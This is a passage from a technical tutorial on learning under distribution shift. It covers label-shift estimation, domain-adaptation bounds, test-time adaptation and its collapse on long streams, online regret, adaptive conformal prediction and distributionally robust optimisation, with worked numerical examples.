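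Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in the new data also appears in the old data, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but a poor one makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 new patients, the fever rule's estimate of the share with flu has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A rule with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.5 would have a standard error of 16 points. If the two rates were equal, the matrix would not be invertible and the flagged share would contain no information about flu.

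Lipton and colleagues also use the classifier as a detector. Under their assumptions, the class proportions have changed if and only if the distribution of the classifier's outputs has changed, which is easy to test even when the inputs are X-ray images with thousands of pixels. The method's weakness is its assumption that each class looks the same as before. Suppose 30% of patients have flu, but a new virus gives a fever to 20% of the others instead of 10%. The rule then flags 41% of patients, and the formula puts the share with flu at 39%. Label shift cannot push the flagged share below 10% or above 90%, so the clinic would notice that something was wrong only if the share fell outside that range.

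### A bound with a term nobody can measure

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do not assume that either factor of the distribution stays fixed. They prove that for binary classification with the 0–1 loss, every predictor $f$ in the class satisfies

$$R_{\text{new}}(f) \;\le\; R_{\text{old}}(f) + D + \lambda.$$

The first term is the risk on the old distribution, which the learner can estimate from its labelled data.

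The second is a measure of how far the inputs have moved,

$$D = \sup_{f, f' \in \mathcal{F}} \left|\Pr_{\text{new}}[f(x) \ne f'(x)] - \Pr_{\text{old}}[f(x) \ne f'(x)]\right|,$$

the largest change in how often two predictors disagree. It resembles the discrepancy of the last section, but it compares predictors with each other and not with the labels, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. A classifier that separates old inputs from new ones is useful here too. If the best one of a suitable class misclassifies 40% of the old inputs and 40% of the new, $D$ is about $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$. If it makes no mistakes, $D$ is 1 and the bound is worthless. Estimating $D$ from a finite sample adds a further error. For the threshold filters, with 10,000 unlabelled messages from each period, the theorem allows 0.19 for this at 95% confidence.

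The last term is the *joint error*,

$$\lambda = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\left[R_{\text{old}}(f) + R_{\text{new}}(f)\right],$$

the lowest total risk that any single predictor achieves on the two distributions. To see where it comes from, let $f^*$ be that predictor. Whenever $f$ errs on a new input, either $f^*$ errs too or the two disagree, so

$$R_{\text{new}}(f) \le R_{\text{new}}(f^*) + \Pr_{\text{new}}[f \ne f^*] \le R_{\text{new}}(f^*) + \Pr_{\text{old}}[f \ne f^*] + D \le R_{\text{new}}(f^*) + R_{\text{old}}(f^*) + R_{\text{old}}(f) + D.$$

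$\lambda$ cannot be estimated from any amount of unlabelled data, because it depends on the new labels. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same, $D$ is zero, but a classifier that got 2% of the old pictures wrong gets 98% of the new ones wrong. Of the three terms, only $\lambda$ changes, rising to 1. A user who computed the first two terms and assumed the third was small would expect an error rate of 2%.

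The covariate shift assumption doesn't always remove this difficulty, even though it forbids such a swap. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the old inputs are the odd multiples of a small number, all with label 0, and the new inputs are the even multiples. The old and new inputs alternate, so $D$ is tiny for threshold classifiers. But no input occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds whether the new labels are all 0 or all 1, and the learner has the same problem as the lender.

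They prove two theorems showing that, under covariate shift, neither a small $D$ alone nor a small $\lambda$ alone guarantees success. In both cases, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling rule meets the conditions but gives the learner an error rate of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. If $D$ and $\lambda$ are both small, the earlier bound already guarantees success for ordinary ERM, even without covariate shift.

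Importance weighting is consistent with these theorems because it also assumes that the old data cover the new inputs. But Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that the problem remains if each new input has only a tiny probability under the old distribution, because a sample of realistic size would miss nearly all of them. The same email or X-ray rarely occurs twice, so in practice a learner must also assume that similar inputs have similar labels.

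A second pair of examples from the same paper shows that reweighting can help or hurt, depending on whether the labelling rule has changed. Inputs are numbers from 0 to 1. The old inputs are spread evenly over that range, and their labels are negative between 0.7 and 0.9 and positive elsewhere. The new inputs all lie above 0.9. Each available classifier predicts positive below some threshold and negative above it. Plain ERM sets the threshold at 0.7, and importance weighting moves it to 1. If the labelling rule has not changed, plain ERM is wrong on every new input and the reweighted classifier is right on every one. If the labels above 0.9 have flipped, the results are reversed. One label from the new data would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

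A learner with a few new labels can also combine them with the old data by minimising $\alpha\hat{R}_{\text{new}}(f) + (1-\alpha)\hat{R}_{\text{old}}(f)$. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues derive the best $\alpha$ from $D$, the two sample sizes and the complexity of the class. In their experiments on sentiment classification, intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better than either dataset alone.

### Adapting a model while it runs

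The methods described so far compare a set of old data with a set of new data. *Test-time adaptation* instead adjusts a trained model on each batch of unlabelled inputs as it arrives, without keeping the old data or the new. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which lose accuracy when pictures are blurred, noisy or foggy.

The best-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced. It lowers the *entropy* of the model's predictions,

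$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is. With two classes it is 0.67 for probabilities of 60% and 40%, 0.33 for 90% and 10%, and zero for certainty. For each batch, Tent does the following.

1. Recompute the averages and variances that the network uses to standardise its internal signals, using only the current batch.
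2. Predict the classes.
3. Take one small step that lowers the average entropy of those predictions, changing only the scales and offsets that follow the standardisation. These are under 1% of the model's parameters, and the change takes effect from the next batch.

Tent relies on the assumption that confident predictions tend to be right, so that making the model more confident also makes it more accurate. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs in 1,000 classes, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, against 49.9% for the first step alone. It also reduced the error of a model trained on photographed house numbers from 18.2% to 10.0% on handwritten digits. When the model was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, its error was already 71.3%, and Tent raised it to 79.8%.

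Entropy is a poor substitute for a loss because it does not depend on which class the model favours. Predictions of 90% cat and 90% dog have the same entropy, so entropy cannot distinguish the two worlds at the start of this section. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of an entropy-based method that differed only in their random seeds. The run that ended with lower entropy (0.241 versus 0.247) was less accurate (34.6% versus 45.1%).

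A model can also reach zero entropy by assigning every input to one class with full confidence. Suppose a model gives two pictures in a batch a 73% chance of being a cat and the third a 73% chance of being a dog, and adaptation can only shift the log-odds of all three by the same amount. Shifting towards "cat" makes two predictions more confident and one less so, which lowers the total entropy. Repeated steps continue this shift until the model classifies the third picture as a cat too. If the model had started out 95% sure of each picture, the shift would have stopped early, with the third still classified as a dog. Collapse is therefore most likely where the model is unsure, which is also where it most needs to adapt.

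Recent experiments are consistent with this account. In models that match images with text, *CAMA* (2026) finds that corruption makes the features of different images more alike and biases the predictions towards a few classes. It also finds that minimising entropy then amplifies this bias. In medical imaging, *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) reports that collapse is more likely the further the model's initial class proportions are from the true ones.

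### Long streams

Early tests were too short to show much of this. In *RDumb* (2023), Press, Schneider and colleagues built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually changes into another. They compared published methods with a crude alternative that minimises entropy but restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps. The table gives the average accuracy of one standard network at three levels of difficulty.

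| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Restandardising each batch only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| Reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Restandardising carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so its errors cannot build up. EATA skips uncertain and repetitive inputs and keeps the parameters near their original values. It was the only earlier adaptive method to avoid collapse with this network. With a vision transformer, however, EATA too did worse than the unadapted model on the medium streams, at 38.5% against 42.0%.

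Newer methods have not removed the problem. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran many of them on the same kind of stream in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. PALM (2025) reached 1.6% accuracy on the easy streams, compared with 33.9% for the unadapted model. REM (2025) raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 55% to 66% on the easy streams but lowered it from 15% to 11% on the hard ones, with large differences between runs.

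Their method resets the model only when its predictions in a batch concentrate on fewer classes than usual, and it restores only the layers nearest the output. On the hard streams, adding it to an existing method gave 22.2% accuracy, compared with 15.4% for resets at fixed intervals. The relative gain is large, but the model still misclassifies more than three-quarters of the images. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated predictions may mean that the model is collapsing or that the images really come from a few classes, and that without labels there is no way to be sure. In their tests, unnecessary resets did little harm.

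A popular safeguard is to train the model on the predictions of a "teacher", whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the model's own. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that this only delays collapse. With one such method, accuracy was 27.3% after a single pass through the corruptions of ImageNet-C, but averaged 7.9% when the sequence ran 20 times, below the 18.0% of the unadapted model. A teacher that never changed gave 31.3% over the same 20 passes. The moving average fails because it gradually replaces the teacher's original parameters with those of the adapted model, which reflect its past mistakes. If each step keeps 99.9% of the old teacher, the original parameters have 37% of the weight after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

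Resets and fixed teachers both work by keeping the model close to its starting point. This suits the benchmarks, where corruptions come and go and the long streams are designed to keep the unadapted model's accuracy constant. These experiments do not test steady drift away from the training data, which would make the starting point an increasingly poor guide.

For short and moderate shifts the results are much better. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested 75 combinations of corruption and severity on small images in ten classes. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average, and restandardising alone raised it by 12.2, so minimising entropy contributed only about one point. Each method they tried lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 cases, mostly mild corruptions on which the original model was already at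 least 90% accurate. They saw no collapse over 256 batches, but Press and colleagues used streams of more than 100,000.

All these methods also have settings, such as the learning rate, that somebody must choose. Cygert and Sójka (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared ways of choosing these settings without the test labels and found that some recent methods then did worse than older ones. The only ways of choosing that worked consistently well used either the original training data or a few labelled test images.

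## What can be guaranteed if no distribution is assumed?

The methods in the last two sections work only if the distribution drifts slowly or some part of it stays fixed. *Online learning* makes no such assumption. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, an adversary chooses the data point, and the learner incurs the predictor's loss on that point. The adversary may know the learner's method and choose the data on which that method performs worst.

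No learner can guarantee a low loss in this game. If the adversary tosses a fair coin for each label, every learner has an expected error rate of 50%. The theory therefore bounds the learner's loss relative to that of a *comparator*, which is a predictor or sequence of predictors evaluated on the same data. Such a bound holds for every data sequence, so it doesn't matter whether the data were drawn from a distribution.

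### Static regret and gradient descent

Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters of the predictor that the learner uses in round $t$, and $\ell_t(\theta)$ the loss that parameters $\theta$ would incur in that round. The *static regret* over $T$ rounds is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single predictor chosen in hindsight:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta_t) - \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta).$$

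If it grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average loss ends up no higher than that of the best fixed predictor.

ERM does not guarantee sublinear static regret. Suppose the labels alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, and ERM chooses between the two constants, breaking ties in favour of 0. It predicts 0 when the label is 1, then 1 when the label is 0, and is wrong every time. Each constant is wrong only half the time, so ERM's static regret is $T/2$.

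*Online gradient descent*, which Zinkevich analysed in 2003, avoids this by changing its predictor only a little in each round. It computes the gradient $g_t$ of the latest loss, takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that would have reduced that loss, and returns to the nearest allowed point if the step leads outside the allowed set:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \Pi\left(\theta_t - \eta\,g_t\right).$$

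For the alternating labels, let $\theta_t$ be the probability of predicting 1, so the expected error is $|\theta_t - y_t|$. The method raises $\theta$ by $\eta$ after every 1 and lowers it by $\eta$ after every 0. If $\theta$ starts at 0.5 and $\eta = 0.01$, then $\theta$ alternates between 0.50 and 0.51. Over 10,000 rounds, the method makes 5,050 errors on average, compared with 5,000 for the best constant and 10,000 for ERM.

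The general bound requires convex losses with gradients no longer than $G$, and an allowed set of diameter $D$. Let $u$ be any fixed comparator. Convexity gives $\ell_t(\theta_t) - \ell_t(u) \le g_t \cdot (\theta_t - u)$, and one step changes the squared distance to $u$ as follows:

$$\|\theta_{t+1} - u\|^2 \le \|\theta_t - u\|^2 - 2\eta\,g_t\cdot(\theta_t - u) + \eta^2 G^2.$$

So a round in which the learner does much worse than $u$ also moves it closer to $u$, apart from the small last term. The squared distance starts at no more than $D^2$ and cannot fall below zero, which limits how often this can happen. Summing over all rounds gives

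$$\text{static regret} \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\,T G^2}{2} = GD\sqrt{T} \quad \text{for } \eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{T}}.$$

*Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) states the same rate. In the example, $G = D = 1$, so the bound is 100, twice the actual regret of 50. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) reports from earlier work that no method can guarantee a better order than $\sqrt{T}$ for convex losses in general.

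### When the best fixed predictor is poor

On the doubling-block sequence, ERM errs on a third to a half of all rounds and still has almost no static regret, because the best constant is nearly as bad. *Dynamic regret* replaces the single comparator with a sequence $u_1, \dots, u_T$ that may change at every step:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u_t).$$

The table shows both kinds of regret after 2,047 labels. The comparator for dynamic regret always predicts the current block's label.

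| Learner | Errors | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always 0" | 682 | 0 | 682 |
| ERM | 687 | 5 | 687 |
| Repeat the last label | 10 | −672 | 10 |

Many papers compare the learner with the best predictor for each round's loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that this demands too much when the data are noisy. If noise flips one label in five, that comparator matches even the flipped labels and never errs, which no learner could do. A more sensible comparator predicts each block's more common label and errs on about 20% of rounds.

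The bound for gradient descent covers both comparators, but it depends on how far they move. The *path length* is the total distance,

$$P = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \|u_t - u_{t-1}\|.$$

When the comparator moves a distance $d$, the learner's squared distance to it can grow by at most $2Dd$. Adding these increases to the earlier derivation gives

$$\text{dynamic regret} \le \frac{D^2 + 2DP}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\,TG^2}{2}.$$

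In the first million labels, the comparator that follows the blocks moves 19 times, so $P = 19$. The regret bound is 20,000 with the step size of 0.001 that suits static regret, and 6,245 with the best step size for this path length, about 0.006. The smaller bound guarantees gradient descent an expected error rate of at most about 20.6% on the noisy labels, while repeating the last label would err on 32%. The comparator that also follows the noise has a path length of about 320,000, and the bound against it is 800,000 errors, which is worse than guessing.

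In general, the best step size gives a dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$, and Zhang and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a better order. Choosing that step size requires knowing the path length $P$. Their method, Ader, avoids this by running several copies of gradient descent in parallel, each with twice the step size of the one before. It averages their predictions, giving each copy a weight that falls exponentially with its past losses. For a million rounds, 11 copies are enough to achieve the optimal order for every path length.

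### Restarting under a variation budget

Path length measures how far the comparator moves. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, instead measure how much the expected losses change. Their learner sees only a noisy version of each gradient, and the *variation budget* $V$ limits the total change in the risks $R_t$:

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{\theta} |R_t(\theta) - R_{t-1}(\theta)| \le V.$$

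The two measures can differ greatly. In the earlier simulation with growing noise, every predictor's risk rose by 2.6, so the variation is 2.6, but the best predictor never moved, so the path length is zero. Conversely, if the risk is almost the same for all predictors, a tiny variation can move the best one from one end of the allowed set to the other.

Besbes and colleagues showed that a procedure can turn any method with low static regret into one with low dynamic regret. It divides the $T$ rounds into batches of length $b$ and restarts the method at the start of each. The procedure has two drawbacks.

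1. Within a batch, the method has static regret of order $\sqrt{b}$. Over $T/b$ batches, this adds up to $T/\sqrt{b}$.
2. The best fixed predictor for a batch may not be the best in each of its rounds. If the risks vary by $V_j$ within batch $j$, the predictor that was best in one round is within $2V_j$ of the best in every other. Over all rounds and batches, this costs at most $2bV$.

If the constant in the first term is 1, the total $T/\sqrt{b} + 2bV$ is smallest at $b = (T/4V)^{2/3}$, and its minimum is about $2.4\,V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds and $V = 10$, the best batch length is about 855 rounds and the regret bound is about 51,000, or 0.05 per round. Choosing the batch length involves the same trade-off as choosing a window, and requires estimating $V$ in advance.

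For convex losses with noisy gradients, no method can guarantee regret of lower order than $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Even with a budget of $V = 1$, that is on the order of 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 when nothing changes. Strongly curved losses improve the order to $\sqrt{VT}$, compared with $\log T$ in the stationary case.

### Change in proportion to time

Besbes and colleagues also prove that if $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, so does the lowest dynamic regret that any method can guarantee. To prove the lower bound, they divide time into batches and toss a coin at the start of each to choose between two almost flat loss functions. The learner needs many noisy observations to tell which one it faces, and by then the batch is nearly over. If the batches have a fixed length, the learner incurs about the same regret in each, so the average regret does not approach zero.

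That average can still be small. If the risks change by at most $\Delta$ per round, then $V = \Delta T$ and the average regret is of order $\Delta^{1/3}$, the cube-root rate from the section on windows. If $V$ grows more slowly than $T$, restarting makes the average regret tend to zero, even if the best predictor never converges. In an example from Besbes and colleagues, the best predictor moves by $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, so it can keep moving indefinitely, but the variation is only of order $\sqrt{T}$.

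The doubling-block sequence is easy by this measure. The losses change only when a new block begins, by 1 each time, so the variation over a million labels is 19. Average dynamic regret can vanish even though the constants' average losses never converge. With the two coins tossed alternately, the frequency of heads converges to one-half, but the risk of always predicting heads changes by 1/3 at every flip, so the variation is about $T/3$. A learner that noticed the alternation would do well, but no method can do well on every sequence with so much variation. Guarantees on dynamic regret depend on how much the risks change per round, which can be large even when long-run averages are stable.

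### Learners that can only move so far

All these results place no limit on how much the learner can change its predictor. In practice, changes can be expensive, as when an investor pays fees to rebalance a portfolio. Patel (2026), in *When Is Tracking Affordable?*, limits the total distance the learner may move to a fixed $S$. If $S$ is below some small constant multiple of the comparator's path length $P$, the worst-case dynamic regret grows in proportion to $T$.

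The proof uses a comparator that jumps back and forth between the two ends of an interval, staying at each for a long time. Even though the learner knows the whole schedule in advance, it cannot follow the comparator without exceeding its budget. In the other direction, gradient descent with a small enough step size stays within the budget, and its average regret vanishes if $S$ becomes ever larger relative to $D + P$. Between these cases, the best achievable rate is unknown.

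Patel also ran simulations with $P = \sqrt{T}$, in which a learner free to move can track the comparator well. As $T$ rose from 250 to 8,000, that learner's average regret fell from 0.060 to 0.011 of the maximum. With a budget of $P/4$, average regret stayed at about 0.5, the same as for a learner that never leaves the middle of the interval.

### A limited number of input distributions

If an adversary chooses the inputs as well as the labels, a learner can fail even on very simple classes. For threshold filters, for example, the adversary can always send a message whose score is at the midpoint of the range of thresholds still consistent with the labels so far, then pick the label by tossing a coin. Some threshold always remains consistent with every label, so the best filter makes no errors, but the learner is wrong half the time on average. The same class is easy to learn from IID data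 because its VC dimension is 1.

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023), in *Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments*, study a case in between. The labels are still adversarial, but each input, given the earlier inputs, is drawn from one of at most $K$ distributions. The learner does not know these distributions, and they may alternate in any order, even at every step. For a class with VC dimension $\nu$, Wu et al. prove that the static regret under the 0–1 loss can be kept to order $\sqrt{KT\nu\log T}$ if $K$ is not too large compared with $T$. This is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ of the best possible. With 10 distributions, a million messages and the threshold filters, this bound is about 1.2% of messages, ignoring constants.

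An older method for IID inputs fails here. It divides time into stages of doubling length and, at the start of each, treats predictors that agreed on all earlier inputs as the same. If every earlier input was one particular email, it may discard the only filter that is right about a second email. If the last stage consists entirely of that second email, the method could be wrong for half of all rounds. Wu and colleagues instead use the inputs to decide when a new stage begins. Their result allows frequent changes of distribution without contradicting the impossibility result above, because it compares the learner with a single fixed predictor. The doubling-block sequence has no inputs, so their bound applies with $K = 1$, but it still only compares the learner with the best constant.

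### Conformal prediction sets

Some users care less about regret than about how often a forecast is wrong. A shop might want a range for tomorrow's demand that contains the actual demand on 90% of days. *Conformal prediction* produces such ranges from any forecasting model in the following steps.

1. Set aside some past data that the model was not trained on.
2. Give each of those data points a *score* that measures how far the model was off, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.
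3. Find a threshold that about 90% of the scores do not exceed.
4. For a new input, include every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With 99 past scores, the threshold is the 90th smallest. If the data are IID, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. This chance is the same however bad the model is, although a bad model gives wide ranges. The result also holds if the data are only *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution.

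The coverage guarantee no longer holds when the distribution drifts. For example, if forecast errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation doubles, ranges that used to contain 90% of outcomes will contain only about 59%.

### Adjusting the level after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this by adjusting the level at which the method operates. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ the level in round $t$, so that the threshold is one that a share $1 - \alpha_t$ of past scores do not exceed. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set misses the outcome and 0 otherwise. The update is

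$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With a target miss rate of 0.1 and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises the level by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss.

The level can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every possible outcome, so it cannot miss and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. A single step is shorter than $\gamma$, so $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$. Adding up the updates, all the intermediate levels cancel:

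$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Dividing by $\gamma T$ and using the limits on $\alpha_{T+1}$ gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

If the starting level is also 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 10,000 steps, the realised error rate is within about 0.018 of the target, so between 8.2% and 11.8%, whatever the data. After 1,000 steps, it is only guaranteed to be within about 0.18, so it could be anywhere from zero to 28%. Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is nearly tight just after a badly chosen start.

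A larger step tightens the bound but makes the sets less stable. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the error rate is within 0.019 of the target after 1,000 steps. But three misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next seven sets contain every possible outcome. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) presents a method that needs no step size, but its error rates may be slightly too high on short streams.

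Gibbs and Candès tested their method, with the smaller step, on the volatility of 12 stocks. They measured coverage, the share of outcomes that the sets contain, over 500-day periods. With a fixed level, coverage moved far from 90% for several stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, it stayed within the range that independent errors at a constant 10% rate would produce. Coverage swung much more widely, even with the adaptive level, when they used the plain forecast error as the score instead of dividing it by the predicted volatility.

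### Sets that cover everything or nothing

The guarantee covers only the average error rate, so a useless method can satisfy it. Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, describe a method that ignores the data and outputs a set containing every possible value on 90% of days and an empty set, or the smallest one allowed, on the rest. If each ten-day cycle has nine full sets followed by one empty set, the error rate after $T$ days is always within $0.9/T$ of the target. This bound is about 200 times tighter than the one for the adaptive method.

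The adaptive method's proof has the same weakness. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) points out that the proof uses only the fact that the method outputs the full set when the level is below 0 and the empty set when it is above 1. For levels in between, the method could output completely random sets and the bound would still hold, so the bound is not evidence that the sets are informative.

Bhatnagar and colleagues reply to this problem by requiring low regret as well. The adaptive update is closely related to gradient descent on the *pinball loss*, as *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. For a threshold $q$ and a score $s$, this loss is

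$$(1-\alpha)(s - q) \text{ if } s > q, \qquad \alpha(q - s) \text{ if } s \le q.$$

The pinball loss penalises both misses and sets that are larger than necessary. Suppose every score is 1 and the largest possible score is 10. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the ten-day cycle, which uses thresholds of 10 and 0, has a loss of 0.9 in every round. A constant threshold of 1 has no loss, so the regret of the cycle grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

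Low regret alone is not enough either. In the same example, a threshold of 0.999 has a loss of only 0.0009 per round but misses every outcome. A sensible method needs both low regret and the right error rate.

Static regret over the whole stream also permits long bad periods, so Bhatnagar and colleagues use a method designed for low regret on every interval of time. Such a method also bounds regret against a comparator that changes over time but stays constant for long stretches, because the learner's regret on each stretch can be added up. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (Liu, Baudry and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument for learners that see only the loss of their own choice. If regret over intervals of length $B$ is of order $\sqrt{B}$, then regret against a comparator with $m$ constant stretches is of order $\sqrt{mT}$.

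Other work controls the error rate itself over short periods. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes earlier methods that guarantee coverage over all intervals of a given width, or over all intervals at once. These guarantees rule out a year of misses followed by nine years of full sets, but not the ten-day cycle, which misses exactly once in any ten consecutive days.

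*Conditional* guarantees require the right error rate within chosen subsets of the rounds, such as weekends. A shop whose ranges are right on 97% of weekdays but only 72.5% of weekend days has 90% coverage overall but does not meet this requirement. *Multivalid* coverage also requires the right error rate among the rounds in which the method used the same threshold. The ten-day cycle fails because its full sets always contain the outcome and its empty sets never do.

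### The cost of an exact error rate

A tight guarantee for arbitrary data can make predictions worse if the data turn out to be IID. A method with an error probability of exactly 10% in each of ten million rounds would make a million errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 950. The adaptive method with the smaller step must stay within 181 of a million, so it has to keep making its sets too large or too small to offset chance runs of hits and misses.

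Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out when guaranteeing long-run coverage on every data sequence must make coverage less accurate on IID data. They require the error rate to be within order $T^{-\beta}$ of the target on every sequence. They then add up, over all $T$ rounds, how far the probability of covering the next outcome is from 90% when the data are IID. For $\beta$ up to 1/2, this total can be as low as order $\sqrt{T}$, the same as for ordinary conformal prediction. For larger $\beta$, it is at least of order $T^\beta$. The adaptive method with a constant step size has $\beta = 1$, so its total is of order $T$, the largest order possible.

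Shrinking the steps over time reduces the penalty, but not to the minimum. At $\beta = 1/2$ and 10,000 rounds, the total penalty is of order 1,000 for the adaptive method and of order 100 for the best one. Gui and colleagues achieve the minimum by using ordinary conformal sets and overriding them only when the error count is about to break its limit. If the distribution later drifts, this method still keeps the long-run error rate within its limit, but the limit allows longer runs of errors than a constant step would.

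An even stricter requirement is that the number of misses never exceed its quota. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a factory that can correct one omitted fault for every ten parts it inspects and cannot use future corrections early. With a 10% quota, the first nine sets must contain everything. Later sets must also be larger than usual whenever the quota is nearly used up, even if the data are IID and the method knows their distribution. Under suitable conditions, the smallest possible total of extra set size over $T$ rounds is of order $\log T$ if it is judged only at a known end date, $T^{1/3}$ if the expected total must be low at every date, and $\sqrt{T}$ if the worst date is picked in hindsight. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, these are about 14, 100 and 1,000. Liu proves the rates only for IID data, so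 how much extra set size such a quota requires under drift remains open.

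## Can a learner prepare for a set of possible futures?

Regret bounds and conformal sets hold for any data at all, which is often more protection than anyone needs. A shop may know that next month's demand will follow one of a few plausible distributions without knowing which one. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) replaces the single distribution of ordinary risk minimisation with a set $\mathcal{M}$ of distributions. It then chooses the predictor whose largest risk over the set is lowest:

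$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{M}} \; R_P(f).$$

If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the empirical distribution of the past data, this is ERM.

### A forecast for two possible chances

Suppose the chance of an event will be either 0.9 or 0.3, and squared error is the loss for a forecast $q$. If the chance is $p$, the risk is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Minimising the average of the two risks gives $q = 0.6$, and minimising the larger one gives $q = 0.5$.

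| Forecast | Risk if the chance is 0.9 | Risk if the chance is 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Compared with a forecast of 0.6, the robust forecast of 0.5 lowers the largest risk by 0.05 and raises the other by 0.07. Someone who thinks there is at least a 42% probability that the chance is 0.9 would do better on average with 0.6. ERM would also choose 0.5 if a third of the data came from the distribution with a chance of 0.9 and two-thirds from the other.

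The chance of 0.3 gets more weight because it makes the event harder to predict. Even a forecaster who knew the chance would have a risk of 0.21 in that case, compared with 0.09 in the other. Subtracting these unavoidable risks and minimising the largest excess gives $q = 0.6$ again, with an excess of 0.09 in both cases. So the robust answer depends on whether one wants to limit the total risk or only the avoidable part.

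### What the adversary may change

DRO resembles a game in which an adversary sees the predictor and then picks the worst distribution for it from $\mathcal{M}$. The usual choices of $\mathcal{M}$ differ in what the adversary can do.

A *divergence ball* lets it reweight the past data. With $\hat{P}$ as the empirical distribution, the ball contains every $P$ for which

$$\sum_z \hat{P}(z)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{P(z)}{\hat{P}(z)}\right) \le r.$$

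*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives two prominent choices of $\phi$: $\phi(t) = t\log t$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\phi(t) = (t-1)^2$ for the chi-squared divergence. Neither divergence lets the adversary add an outcome that never occurred in the data. Some other divergences do, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, calls this "popping".

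For a small chi-squared ball, the largest risk is the average past loss plus $\sqrt{r}$ times the standard deviation of the losses. The spam filter in the first section had a loss of 10 on 1% of messages and 1 on another 2%, so its risk was 0.12. A second filter that never blocks legitimate mail but lets through spam amounting to 12% of messages has the same risk. With $r = 0.1$, their largest risks are 0.44 and 0.22, so DRO selects the second filter, which avoids the rare mistakes with high loss. Under the 0–1 loss, the largest risk depends only on the error rate and never falls as that rate rises, so a filter that ERM selects also minimizes the largest risk.

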